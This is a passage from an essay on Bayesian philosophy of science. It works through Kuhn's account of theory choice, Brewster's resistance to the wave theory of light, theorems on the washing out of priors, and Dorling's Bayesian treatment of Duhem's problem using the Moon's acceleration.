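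So Bayesian scoring escapes Arrow's theorem, but the scientist must already have numbers to put in. Kuhn's criteria play the role of voters in the theorem, and on Salmon's account at least two of them, simplicity and consistency, have to be combined into the prior before it is multiplied by the likelihood. An astronomer who can say only that Copernicus's system is simpler and Ptolemy's is more consistent with physics still has to decide how much each criterion matters. If she is comparing several theories and has only rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to the way she forms her prior.

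Salmon's success rates would solve this if the astronomer could find them, because simplicity and consistency could then both be measured by how much they improve a theory's chances. But Salmon himself said that there is no precise measure of simplicity and that estimates of priors are rough. Two astronomers with the same training might reasonably value simplicity quite differently. Okasha saw the same pattern in Sen's approach generally. Extra information makes rules possible, but usually many of them, which is the situation Kuhn described. Bayesians reply that they have special arguments for multiplying priors by likelihoods. Those arguments may well be correct, but they apply only after the astronomer has chosen her prior.

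## Why reasonable scientists disagree and when evidence brings them together

Different priors can explain why some scientists resist a revolution for longer than others. Kuhn held that they are not wrong to resist, since in these matters "neither proof nor error is at issue". He traced their resistance to confidence that the old paradigm will eventually solve its problems. During normal science, the same confidence keeps researchers working on a hard puzzle when they might otherwise give up on the paradigm. Hold-outs often have good arguments too. Priestley pointed out, with great success, that Lavoisier's early theory of oxygen could not account for the many new gases chemists were finding. The burning of hydrogen also seemed to favour phlogiston until chemists discovered the composition of water.

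In *Kuhn, Bayes and 'Theory-Choice'* (2000), the philosopher John Worrall accepts that eminent scientists often hold out against a new theory, but thinks Kuhn judged them too leniently. He argues that if those who switch and those who stay are always equally rational, then Kuhn has no account of good scientific reasoning, because such an account should imply that some of them made a mistake. Worrall thinks the question is too abstract to settle without a detailed example, so he uses the case of a physicist who held out against the wave theory of light.

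### David Brewster and the wave theory

Physicists in the early nineteenth century had two main theories of light. One was the corpuscular theory, usually attributed to Newton, in which light is a stream of particles. The other was the wave theory, which Fresnel had worked out in detail, in which light is a vibration in the ether, an invisible medium that fills space. By the 1830s most specialists in optics preferred the wave theory. George Airy, a Cambridge astronomer, began a textbook on it in 1831 by calling it "certainly true". In 1833 William Whewell reported that its supporters thought it almost as certain as universal gravitation.

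The Scottish physicist David Brewster, a biographer of Newton, disagreed. He joked about his own urge to support "the falling temple in which Newton once worshipped". But he was also an outstanding experimenter. He found the law that connects a transparent substance's refractive index with the angle at which it polarizes reflected light, and he discovered biaxial crystals, a new class that split a ray of light in two.

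Brewster granted that the wave theory had been more successful than its rival. He especially admired a prediction by the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, who deduced from Fresnel's theory that a narrow ray would spread into a cone if it passed through a certain kind of crystal in exactly the right direction. Humphrey Lloyd confirmed this in 1833. As Worrall points out, hardly anyone could have come across such an effect without first using a theory to work out where to look.

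Brewster nevertheless thought the wave theory was false. He allowed that it must contain some true principle, but pointed out that twenty different theories might share that principle and explain the same facts. He also could not believe in the ether that the theory required, which nobody could see, touch or weigh and which stretched from our eyes to the farthest stars.

Brewster also had a more specific objection to the wave theory. When he passed sunlight through certain substances and then through a prism, sharp dark lines crossed the spectrum because the substance had absorbed some colours and let their close neighbours through. One compound of chromium transmitted red rays with refractive indices of 1.6272 and 1.6274 in flint glass, but stopped a red ray with an index of 1.6273. A thin layer of nitrous acid gas produced about two thousand such lines, while the same substance as a liquid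 produced none. On the wave theory, the ether inside the gas had to vibrate freely at two almost identical wavelengths and not at all at one in between. Brewster knew of nothing similar in sound. He could imagine a medium that carried high notes and blocked low ones, but not one that carried two neighbouring notes and blocked a note between them.

Airy answered in an open letter in May 1833. He agreed that the wave theory did not explain absorption, but neither did the corpuscular theory. Light that passes through an absorbing substance still reflects, refracts and interferes in the usual way, so he expected that physicists could add a theory of absorption later without disturbing the rest. He pointed out that Newton would never have arrived at universal gravitation if he had insisted on explaining magnetism at the same time. Airy also rejected the remark about twenty theories. He granted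 that such a case might be imaginable, but said that in optics no other theory came close to explaining what the wave theory explained.

Airy and Baden Powell, a professor of geometry at Oxford, also had a precedent. Two overlapping beams normally produce bright and dark fringes, but Fresnel and François Arago had found that the fringes vanish if the beams are polarized at right angles. This seemed to refute the wave theory. Fresnel had assumed that light waves vibrate along their direction of travel, as sound waves do. He now supposed that they vibrate across it, which explained the missing fringes. Hamilton's prediction later followed from this new assumption. The wave theory had turned one serious failure into a success and might do so again, and Powell wrote in 1841 that no sound philosopher would think of abandoning "so hopeful a track".

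### The same evidence with different priors

Brewster and Airy knew the same experimental results, and each understood the other's arguments. Worrall suggests that a Bayesian can explain their disagreement by supposing that they started with different priors. If Brewster initially thought an all-pervading ether very improbable, he would have needed much more evidence than Airy to accept it.

Suppose that a moderate scientist begins with odds of 2 to 1 against the wave theory, while a sceptic begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. Assume for simplicity that either the wave theory or the corpuscular theory is true. A series of experiments then gives results that are each five times likelier on the wave theory, and that are independent of one another given either theory. Every result divides the odds against the wave theory by 5. The moderate's odds go from 2:1 to 2:5 after one result, so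 she now prefers the wave theory. The sceptic's odds fall to 200:1, 40:1, 8:1 and 1.6:1, and only the fifth result takes them past even, to 0.32:1. The probabilities they give the wave theory are:

| Results so far | Moderate | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 71% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 11% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 76% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 94% |

From the first result until the fifth, the two scientists prefer different theories, although they agree about every experiment and neither has made a mistake. The table also shows that shared evidence can widen a disagreement before narrowing it. The gap between them grows from 33 percentage points at the start to about 90 after two results, then shrinks to 6 after four more. An observer who arrived after the second result would see one scientist nearly certain of the wave theory and another who dismissed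 it, and might well conclude that evidence had no influence on them.

If scientists' priors vary widely, the same arithmetic produces something like the gradual change Kuhn described, in which scientists convert a few at a time until only a few hold-outs remain. The first result converts everyone whose prior odds against the new theory were below 5 to 1, the second those whose prior odds were between 5 to 1 and 25 to 1, and so on.

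Real evidence accumulates less neatly. Once the wave theory had correctly predicted the fringes from one narrow slit, even someone who doubted the ether would have expected it to succeed with a slightly wider slit. The second experiment therefore had a likelihood ratio much closer to 1. Brewster's dark lines may have counted against the wave theory, so the odds may not always have moved in the same direction.

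### What the convergence theorems promise

Bayesians call the effect in the table the "washing out" of priors, because starting opinions matter less and less as evidence comes in. The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart named the hope behind it the optimistic thesis. *Change My View?* (2026) summarizes this thesis as the claim that rational people who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. Mathematicians have proved several versions of it, each under certain assumptions.

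The best-known version is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It applies to two people who observe the same endless sequence of events and update by conditionalization. They may disagree at first about how probable any event is, provided they agree about which events have probability zero. With probability 1, their opinions about the future will then merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks towards zero as they observe more. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people can have quite different expectations about the bias, but after enough tosses both will learn what it is.

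Dogmatism is the clearest way to violate the condition about zero probabilities. An astronomer who gives Copernicus's theory a prior of zero will still give it probability zero whatever the telescope shows. But people who are not dogmatic about anything in particular can also violate the condition. Suppose one person is sure a coin is fair, while another spreads her belief evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1. The first gives probability 1 to the claim that the proportion of heads will settle at exactly one half. The second gives this claim probability 0, because one half is a single point among infinitely many. If the coin is fair, they will come to agree closely about the next toss, but they will never agree about whether the proportion will settle at exactly one half.

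*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary. The argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose the condition fails, so that one person gives a series of events probabilities that shrink to zero, while the other gives every event in the series a probability above, say, 10 percent. If their opinions merged, there would be a date by which they almost agreed about everything, whatever they had observed. There are only finitely many things they could have observed by then, so for an event far enough along the series, the first person's probability would be tiny after any of these observations. The second person's would then have to be small too. But the second person's starting probability is an average of the probabilities they might hold at that date, so it could not have been above 10 percent.

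The theorem is also about predictions, and people can agree on all of their predictions without agreeing on a theory. Tycho's system and Copernicus's, for instance, give the same positions for the planets. Two astronomers who favoured different systems could come to agree on Mars's position every night for the next thousand years without changing their odds between the two systems. Priors for theories wash out only if some of the evidence distinguishes between the theories, as a shift in the apparent positions of the stars eventually would.

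*Essays on Learning and Induction* states these results in terms of what Bayesians themselves are certain of, namely that their opinions will converge to the truth and merge with other people's. Someone who is completely convinced of the corpuscular theory is also certain that his opinions will converge to the truth, since he thinks they are already there. The theorems therefore show that a Bayesian has no reason, from her own point of view, to expect permanent error, but they don't guarantee that she will avoid it.

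Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree. As *Change My View?* explains, if their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal. (Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on.) The theorem does not require an endless supply of evidence, but it does require a shared prior, which Brewster and Airy seem to have lacked.

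### Disagreement about likelihoods

In the table, both scientists accepted that each result was five times more likely on the wave theory. Salmon noted that priors wash out only when scientists agree in this way. Brewster and Airy had no such agreement about the dark lines. Brewster thought the lines would be very surprising if light were a wave, while Airy thought they were about equally mysterious on either theory.

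They disagreed because they had different views about what the ether inside a gas is like. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dark lines have a probability of 0.2 on the corpuscular theory. On the wave theory, their probability is 0.01 if the ether is a simple medium, like the air that carries sound, and 0.4 if it has a more complicated structure. If Brewster is 90 percent confident that any ether would be simple, his probability for the lines on the wave theory is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049, so the lines favour the corpuscular theory by about 4 to 1. If Airy thinks the two kinds of ether equally probable, he gets 0.205, and the lines make almost no difference to him. A third physicist who is 90 percent confident that the ether is complicated gets 0.361, so for her the lines are evidence for the wave theory.

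Brewster and the third physicist have therefore moved in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Economists call this polarization, and for some time it seemed incompatible with Bayesian reasoning. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) describes a proof that polarization cannot happen when people are uncertain about only one quantity with finitely many possible values. The moderate and the sceptic were in that position, and they always moved the same way. Earlier work that the paper reviews suggests that polarization requires uncertainty about a second matter, as in the ether example.

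More evidence could help if it showed what the ether was like, since Brewster and Airy would then agree about the likelihoods. But *Bayesian Polarization* discusses other results showing that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about the likelihoods can leave people in substantial disagreement, even with unlimited evidence. This matters more for Kuhn's cases than the problem of zero priors does, because few scientists regard a serious rival theory as strictly impossible, but during a revolution they very often disagree about what to expect if it were true.

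### Three things left to the individual

Worrall objects that, even when all the conditions hold, the theorems guarantee agreement only in the limit, which scientists never reach. Take the series of results that were each five times more likely on the wave theory. After twenty of them, the evidence favours that theory by 5²⁰ to 1, or about 95 trillion to 1. Someone who started with odds of 100 trillion to 1 against it would still prefer the corpuscular theory, without having broken any Bayesian rule. After any number of results, a sufficiently extreme prior would have the same effect. Worrall's own example is a person who today prefers special creation to Darwin's theory. There must be some prior from which she could have reached this opinion by conditionalizing correctly on all the fossil evidence.

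Pure Bayesianism therefore agrees with Kuhn that resistance never becomes illogical. Worrall thinks this merely shows that Bayesians share Kuhn's problem of leaving too much to the individual.

Worrall thinks that philosophers have paid too little attention to two other parts of the problem besides the familiar one, priors. One is the choice of evidence. In the pure theory, a statement counts as evidence for a person when she becomes certain of it. The theory doesn't restrict what she may be certain of. If she is convinced that a needle points to 5 when everyone else in the laboratory sees it pointing to 10, or that aliens abducted her, she has to conditionalize on that. A Bayesian can instead use Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which allows for evidence she is less than certain of, but her degree of certainty is then just as personal.

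Bayesian conditionalization applies only if nothing in a person's background knowledge has changed apart from the new evidence. Worrall imagines a creationist who starts with a very high prior for her theory, which the evidence gradually lowers. She then comes to feel that her whole view of the world has shifted. Since her old probabilities depended on her old background knowledge, she assigns new priors, and creationism again gets a very high one. A Bayesian would condemn her if she were pretending, but Worrall argues that if her feeling is sincere, the pure theory gives no grounds for calling her irrational.

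Resetting priors is a more serious problem for the convergence theorems than starting with an extreme one. The sceptic in the table, who started with odds of 1,000 to 1, was persuaded after five results. If she had reset her odds to 1,000 to 1 after every fourth result, she would never have been persuaded.

A Bayesian will object that the creationist has cheated, because she still knows the results of the four experiments and a change of outlook does not make them any less telling. This seems right in her case, but it is awkward as a general rule. An astronomer who stopped taking Aristotle's physics for granted when he considered Copernicus's theory was also starting over with new odds. Bayesians who forbid such changes cannot describe what he did. Those who permit them need some reason beyond the laws of probability for saying that his change was legitimate and hers was not.

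### Limits on priors

The most natural remedy is to add rules to the pure theory. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony proposed tempered personalism, on which degrees of belief are personal but must respect what experience has taught about science. As Salmon describes it, scientists have made real progress for several centuries, so a hypothesis that serious researchers put forward in earnest has some chance of being true and should not get a prior of zero. Claims to certainty have often turned out badly, so no theory should get a prior of 1. Science is difficult, and the right theory has often been one that nobody had yet thought of, so scientists should give each available theory a fairly low prior and keep a good deal of probability for the catch-all.

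The first two rules keep scientists from closing their minds to a serious proposal, which is one condition of the convergence theorems. The advice about the catch-all also makes sense of Brewster's position. Suppose he gave the wave theory a probability of 25 percent, the corpuscular theory 1 percent, and the possibility that both were false 74 percent. He could then say that the evidence strongly favoured the wave theory over its rival and that the wave theory was probably false. Worrall thinks these opinions were compatible and entirely reasonable. Brewster's doubts about the wave theory proved correct when physicists gave up the elastic ether some seventy years later.

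However, tempering requires only that a prior be above zero, so it allows 1 in 100 trillion as well as 1 in 1,001. Salmon's requirement that priors reflect the past success of similar hypotheses would exclude 1 in 100 trillion, since nobody has a record of trillions of failed theories to base it on, but it is less clear that it would exclude 1 in 1,001.

*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) suggests that Bayesians should first ask what they want from their posteriors, and then choose priors that will deliver it. The approach has roots in work by Shimony, Rudolf Carnap and David Freedman. In the version the paper defends, the basic requirement is that a person's opinions should converge to the truth as evidence accumulates. This gives a principled reason to reject priors of zero. It also seems to count against the creationist, because someone who starts again whenever her theory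 falls behind will not converge to the truth if the theory is false. But it offers little help with a decision that scientists have to make now, because even someone who starts at 100 trillion to 1 against the true theory will eventually converge to it if the evidence separates it from its rival.

Some philosophers doubt that further rules would solve the problem. *Beyond Bayesianism* (2022), a reply to the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman, argues that to explain why scientific methods succeed, Bayesians need both objective priors and a reason to believe that scientists' priors usually have the values that make those methods sensible. Attempts to make priors objective have a poor record, so each extra condition gives Bayesians something else to justify.

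Other Bayesians accept that priors are personal and deny that this is a defect. They compare probability theory to deductive logic, which can show that a person's beliefs contradict one another, but which nobody expects to supply her premises. Probability theory, they say, is a logic for degrees of belief, and it doesn't have to establish which side of a scientific dispute is right. It can still help the people in the dispute. If Brewster and Airy had written down their probabilities, they would have found that they agreed about conical refraction and disagreed about the ether, and that an experiment on the ether would do more to settle their dispute than another prediction about crystals.

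This reply is consistent, but it concedes Worrall's complaint. He holds that at each stage of a dispute there is an objective fact about how the argument stands, and that a theory of scientific reasoning should let us work out what it is. For example, he defends Brewster's doubts about the ether, but thinks Brewster was simply wrong if he expected the corpuscular theory to recover. Its supporters had needed forces that switched between attraction and repulsion over minute distances to explain the fringes at the edges of shadows, and Jean-Baptiste Biot had given the particles poles and complicated rotations to explain polarization. None of this had led to a successful new prediction, and by 1830 they had run out of ideas. Wave theorists still had some. For example, they could not yet explain why different colours travel at different speeds in glass, but they had been assuming the simplest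 possible kind of elastic ether, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy and others were already trying more complicated ones.

A Bayesian can agree with all of this and can treat the corpuscular theory's record as evidence about its future. But without some rule beyond coherence and conditionalization, she cannot say that Brewster had to give that record as much weight as Worrall does.

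## Anomalies, auxiliary assumptions and crisis

When beams of light polarized at right angles failed to produce fringes, Fresnel kept the wave theory and changed his assumption about how light waves vibrate. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why such a change is always logically possible. Worrall points out that Duhem's explanation came about thirty years before Popper argued that scientific theories must be falsifiable.

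Newton's laws alone are not enough to predict where a planet will appear in the sky. An astronomer also needs the masses of the sun and the other planets, and has to assume that no unknown body is nearby and that the telescope works properly. Philosophers call these extra assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the theory (T) and the auxiliaries (A) together entail that the planet will be in one place and it turns up in another, at least one of them is false. Duhem's problem is that the observation does not show whether to give up T or A.

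Duhem's point makes normal science look more reasonable. One auxiliary assumption is always that the scientist has made no mistake. Suppose one long calculation in ten contains an error, and an astronomer thinks the accepted theory has a one in a hundred chance of being false. When a prediction fails, a mistake is then about ten times as likely as a false theory to be responsible. Kuhn held in his essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Alan Musgrave, that tests in normal science test the scientist rather than the theory.

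Kuhn also argued that every theory faces some anomalies, so if any mismatch were enough to refute a theory, "all theories ought to be rejected at all times". He thought that counting only severe mismatches would require a measure of how improbable a mismatch makes a theory, and he expected any such measure to run into the same difficulties as earlier attempts to say how probable evidence makes a theory. Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, suggests that Kuhn's underlying concern was Duhem's problem, because a scientist who cannot tell whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is at fault cannot tell how severe an anomaly is. Bayesians think they can supply the measure that Kuhn doubted.

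### The Moon's acceleration

Their standard example concerns the Moon, which astronomers had found to be speeding up very slightly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newtonian theory implied the observed rate, and scientists celebrated this as a triumph. Adams, who had also worked on the position of Neptune, later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. With the mistake corrected, the theory no longer gave the right rate, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They gave up an auxiliary hypothesis instead, namely that nothing was noticeably changing the earth's rotation. (Astronomers measured time by the earth's rotation, so if the tides were slowing it down, the Moon would seem to speed up.)

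The philosopher Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that it was rational in this case to count a result as strong evidence if it agreed with the theory and as almost no evidence if it disagreed, although this looks like dogmatism. His *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) restated and extended the calculation.

Let T be the relevant part of Newtonian theory, A the hypothesis that disturbances such as tidal friction are too small to matter, and E the observed acceleration. Dorling gave T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and treated T and A as independent. The priors were his guesses at how a typical mid-nineteenth-century astronomer would have bet.

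Dorling then needed the probability of E given each combination of T and A. If both are true, it is 0, since together they rule E out. If A is false, some poorly understood disturbance is at work, which could have almost any size and act in either direction. He therefore put the chance that it acts in the right direction and is within 10 percent of the right size at 1/20, whether or not T is true.

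In the remaining case, Newtonian theory is false and A is true, so a rival theory has to explain the acceleration without the tides. Most serious rivals implied no lasting acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel did imply one, but Laplace had shown that the effect would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling therefore allowed that about 1/50 of the probability an astronomer gave to rivals might belong to theories with an effect of the right kind. Such a theory would also need to get the size right, which gives 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000.

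| Combination | Prior | Probability of E | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. Of the rows with nonzero products, T is true only in the second, so its posterior is 0.018/0.02006, or 0.897. A is true only in the third, so its posterior is 0.00006/0.02006, or 0.003. The failed prediction has barely lowered the probability of Newtonian theory, but the auxiliary has gone from slightly more probable than not to almost certainly false.

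Newtonian theory survives because its rivals explain the result little better. Averaged over whether A is true, the probability of the result is 0.02 if Newtonian theory is true and 0.0206 if it is false, so the result barely lowers the theory's probability. It counts strongly against A, however, because hardly any theory can explain the acceleration if the earth's rotation is steady.

The same figures explain the astronomers' earlier enthusiasm. If Laplace had been right, the probability of E in the first row would have been 1 instead of 0, and the odds on Newtonian theory would have risen about thirtyfold, from 9:1 to about 270:1. The failure lowers the odds by only 3 percent.

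Dorling checked whether his result depended on his choice of priors. If the auxiliary assumption starts with a probability of 0.99, it falls to 0.165, while the theory falls only to 0.75. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, they fall to 0.56 and 0.067. The less probable assumption therefore doesn't always lose the most probability.

The likelihood in the third row matters much more. Here is what happens if it changes and everything else stays the same:

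| Probability of E if T is false and A is true | Posterior of T | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the rivals predict exactly what astronomers saw, so the failed prediction counts against the theory rather than the auxiliary. Dorling thought this was usual in the social sciences. Marx, for example, predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose instead, as most rival theories gave reason to expect, so blaming an auxiliary could do little to protect Marx's theory.

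A failed prediction can make a theory more probable. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The predicted effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of 2. Physicists still took the experiment as strong support. Dorling explains that physicists had no idea what caused the discrepancy, but there was hardly any reason to expect such an effect without the currents. Relativistic quantum mechanics later accounted for the missing factor.

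### Can the calculation justify any verdict?

Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, criticizes Dorling's calculation as a homework problem in which the philosopher already knows which assumption scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that give that result. A scientist could reverse the result by swapping the numbers for T and A throughout, which would leave the auxiliary with a probability of 0.897 and Newtonian theory with 0.003. Mayo argues that Bayesians replace Duhem's question of which assumption is false with the equally hard question of which probabilities are correct.

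She also objects to the particular numbers. A prior of 0.9 for Newtonian theory leaves only 0.1 for all possible alternatives combined, including those nobody has thought of, which goes against Shimony's advice to keep a good deal of probability for the catch-all. To find the likelihoods, one also has to imagine how a nineteenth-century scientist would have bet on the Moon's acceleration before anyone knew about it.

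Mayo's most interesting criticism concerns the figure of 0.003. The evidence for A was lukewarm to begin with, which is a good reason not to blame Newtonian theory for the failure, but it is not positive evidence that the tides are slowing the earth. To get such evidence, scientists have to investigate the tides, and she thinks their opinion of Newtonian theory should play no part. They need a severe test, one that would very probably expose an error in the auxiliary if there were one. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, goes further and rejects Duhem's picture of auxiliaries as premises that have to be true, regarding them instead as tools that only have to be reliable.

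A Bayesian can meet part of this criticism. In Dorling's example, opinions about Newton make little difference to the verdict on the auxiliary. An astronomer who gave Newtonian theory a prior of only 0.1, and otherwise agreed with Dorling's figures, would still end with a probability below 3 percent for A. Only extreme priors can reverse the verdict, since with Dorling's likelihoods the auxiliary cannot end above one half unless it starts above 98 percent. To reach the opposite verdict, an astronomer who was less sure of the auxiliary would have to believe that rivals to Newton made the acceleration likely and that tidal friction did not. Astronomers could argue about these definite claims by working out what the rivals implied. But Mayo is right that those arguments would matter most, and that Bayes's theorem provides no method for studying tides.

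The solar eclipse of 1919 is a good test because Dorling and Mayo both discuss it. Einstein's theory predicted how far the sun would bend starlight. At Sobral in Brazil, the results from one telescope matched Einstein's prediction and those from another matched Newton's. Astronomers threw out the results that matched Newton's. Dorling argues that heat could have distorted the larger mirror in a way that moved the images from Einstein's prediction towards Newton's, while nobody could think of a fault that would have had the opposite effect on the other telescope. The two results together were therefore much more probable on Einstein's theory. Mayo replies that a detailed analysis of the data settled the matter, and that nobody cared how strongly Arthur Eddington, who argued for discarding the results, believed in Einstein's theory. The two accounts are compatible, because Dorling's likelihoods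 summarize what the astronomers had reason to think about the mirrors and Mayo describes how they got those reasons.

Other Bayesians have claimed more. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach gave a similar calculation and concluded that the Bayesian model is "essentially correct", since it agrees with how scientists assign blame. Mayo answers that being able to reconstruct a decision afterwards does not show that the model is correct, and that her own approach can reconstruct the same decisions. John Earman, who is more sympathetic to Bayesianism than Mayo, called the Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem a highly qualified success.

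Michael Strevens accepted that there was something wrong with the usual calculation. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argued that it begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and proposed a different Bayesian one. His idea is to isolate the effect of learning only that T and A are not both true. If they are independent, the new probability of T is

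P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A))

With priors of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary A, the theory's posterior probability is 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, and A's is 0.13. The formula requires no likelihoods, so nobody has to guess what unknown rivals would predict. It also sensibly implies that a theory loses more probability when the auxiliary is well established.

Strevens's formula also shows how much Dorling's result depends on the rivals. If A has a prior probability of 0.99, the formula lowers the probability of Newtonian theory to 0.08, whereas Dorling's calculation leaves it at 0.75. The only difference is that Dorling accounts for how badly the rivals explain the Moon. Strevens's approach still needs priors for T and A, so Mayo's question about where the numbers come from remains.

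### The price of a rescue

Scientists who blame an auxiliary assumption usually replace it with another. Salmon called the replacement a plausible scenario, an account of how the anomalous result could have occurred even if the theory is true. In one of his examples, Copernicus's system implied an apparent shift of the stars that even Tycho could not detect. Copernicans could explain this by supposing that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible.

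This was hard to believe at the time. The distances had to be almost unimaginably large, there was no independent reason to accept them, and, as Salmon mentions, Christians disliked the idea of heaven being so far away. Tycho's system kept the earth still, so it needed no such assumption. Unlike Ptolemy's system, it also agreed with the phases of Venus.

Suppose that an astronomer considers Copernicus's and Tycho's systems equally probable before thinking about the stars, and gives the enormous distances a probability of 1/20 if Copernicus is right. The absence of a visible shift then has a likelihood of 1/20 on Copernicus's system and 1 on Tycho's, so the odds become 20 to 1 in Tycho's favour. A Copernican might object that this is unfair, because Copernicus's system combined with very distant stars makes the absence of a shift certain. That is true, but the combination has a lower prior.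 In general, for a theory T and a scenario A,

P(T and A) = P(T) × P(A | T)

Adding the scenario raises the likelihood from 1/20 to 1 but divides the prior by 20, so the odds are still 20 to 1. The penalty is the same size but now falls on the prior instead of the likelihood.

A scenario is still useful, partly because it gives scientists something to investigate. Astronomers eventually measured the shift for some of the nearer stars and calculated their distances, which were indeed enormous.

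Scenarios also vary greatly in plausibility. Fresnel's assumption that light vibrates across its direction of travel was plausible enough to become part of the wave theory. The ether was much harder to accept, because it had to be dense enough to carry such waves but thin enough for planets to pass through without slowing down. Physicists argued about it into the twentieth century. Sometimes nobody finds even an implausible scenario. Supporters of the corpuscular theory never had one for Poisson's bright spot, and neither side had one for Brewster's dark lines.

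Mayo reasonably worries that this procedure can make the comparison rest entirely on priors, the most disputed part of the Bayesian account, because both likelihoods are 1 if both sides find scenarios that entail the evidence. In the parallax case, though, the disputed prior was largely an opinion about the distance of the stars, which better telescopes could settle.

An ad hoc hypothesis is one that scientists introduce only to save a theory. Introducing one is not illegitimate in itself, but part of the problem with such hypotheses is that they are often improbable given everything else scientists know. Gershman (2019) applies this reasoning to ordinary people. He points out that explaining away unwelcome evidence, which psychologists commonly treat as a flaw in human thinking, can also lead to discoveries, as it did in the search for Neptune.

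### Crisis as accumulated cost

A crisis might be seen as the point at which the auxiliary assumptions added to save a paradigm have lowered its probability too far. Suppose that an old theory starts with odds of 20 to 1 over a rival. Its defenders deal with a series of anomalies by adding auxiliaries, each reasonable on its own, with a probability of 0.7 given the theory and the auxiliaries already in place. The rival predicts all of the same facts without added assumptions. After eight auxiliaries, the odds have fallen to about 1.15 to 1, and the ninth takes them below even.

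This resembles Kuhn's description of late Ptolemaic astronomy, in which each correction was minor but the result was a monster. But Copernicus's system also needed many circles. If auxiliary assumptions lower a rival's probability by the same factor as the old theory's, the odds between them don't change. So the accumulated loss harms a theory only if some alternative has lost less.

In *Evidence and Elimination*, Costa (2025) builds a general account on this comparison, in which evidence falsifies a theory when it makes the theory's probability negligible compared with a rival's. Following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, he illustrates this with two planets.

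For Uranus, Costa compares the hypothesis that an unseen planet was pulling on it with the hypothesis that its deviations from the calculated path were random errors of measurement. The strength of the pull is unknown, so he averages the likelihood over all possible strengths, weighted by their priors. (Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood.) The ratio in favour of the planet is

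(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp(½ × z² × λ/(1 + λ))

Here z measures how closely the deviations match the pattern a planet would produce, and λ increases with the amount of data and with the range of strengths allowed in advance. If λ = 100, a poor match of z = 1 gives a ratio of about 0.16, so the extra planet makes the explanation worse. At the same λ, a match of z = 5 gives a ratio of about 24,000 in the planet's favour. The ratio penalises an auxiliary that could have fitted many different results, but a close enough match outweighs the penalty.

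This makes sense of the search for Neptune. Costa claims that it also shows why Newtonian theory survived, but that is less clear, because both hypotheses assume that Newton was right. Comparing Newton's theory with a rival would require knowing how well a different law of gravity could have explained Uranus's orbit.

Costa's treatment of Mercury does include a rival. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newtonian theory implies, with an uncertainty of about half a second. Astronomers suggested that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was responsible. Costa first supposes that Vulcan's effect could easily have been anything up to about 20 seconds in either direction and might have been larger. The evidence then favors general relativity, which entails a figure of about 43 with nothing to adjust, by about 400 to 1. He next takes into account that astronomers looked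 for Vulcan for decades and never found it, which makes a large effect from Vulcan very improbable and raises the ratio above 10¹⁷ to 1.

The second number is too large to take literally, because it holds only if the searches were subject to nothing but well-behaved random errors. If a physicist allows even one chance in a thousand that the searches were worthless, the ratio drops below a million to 1. That would still persuade almost anyone. Astronomers looked for both planets and found only one, so Costa is surely right that the difference between the two cases lies in the auxiliaries.

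Costa applies the same framework to Kuhn. During normal science the dominant theory remains more probable than its rivals, a crisis begins when accumulated evidence gives the alternatives greater support, and a revolution makes the old theory's probability negligible. But this puts the crisis too late. In Kuhn's account, a crisis typically comes before there is a good alternative and prompts scientists to look for one.

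### Losing confidence without a rival

In *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science: Lakatos Meets Bayes*, Hartmann (2024) suggests a model that avoids this difficulty. He defends Bayesianism as a productive research programme, but doubts that Dorling's calculation would have impressed Lakatos and thinks earlier Bayesian accounts of Kuhn were not entirely successful. He models the decision an individual scientist faces when an anomaly persists. She has some degree of belief that the paradigm contains a solution, lowers it each time she fails to find one, and at some point gives up. If enough of her colleagues do the same, another theory will eventually replace the old one.

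Hartmann gives no numbers, but suppose the scientist is 95 percent confident that a solution exists, and each serious attempt has a 20 percent chance of finding it if it does. A failure is certain if no solution exists and 80 percent likely if one does, so each failure multiplies the odds that a solution exists by 0.8. Her confidence is still about 94 percent after one failure, but it falls to 67 percent after ten and below half after fourteen.

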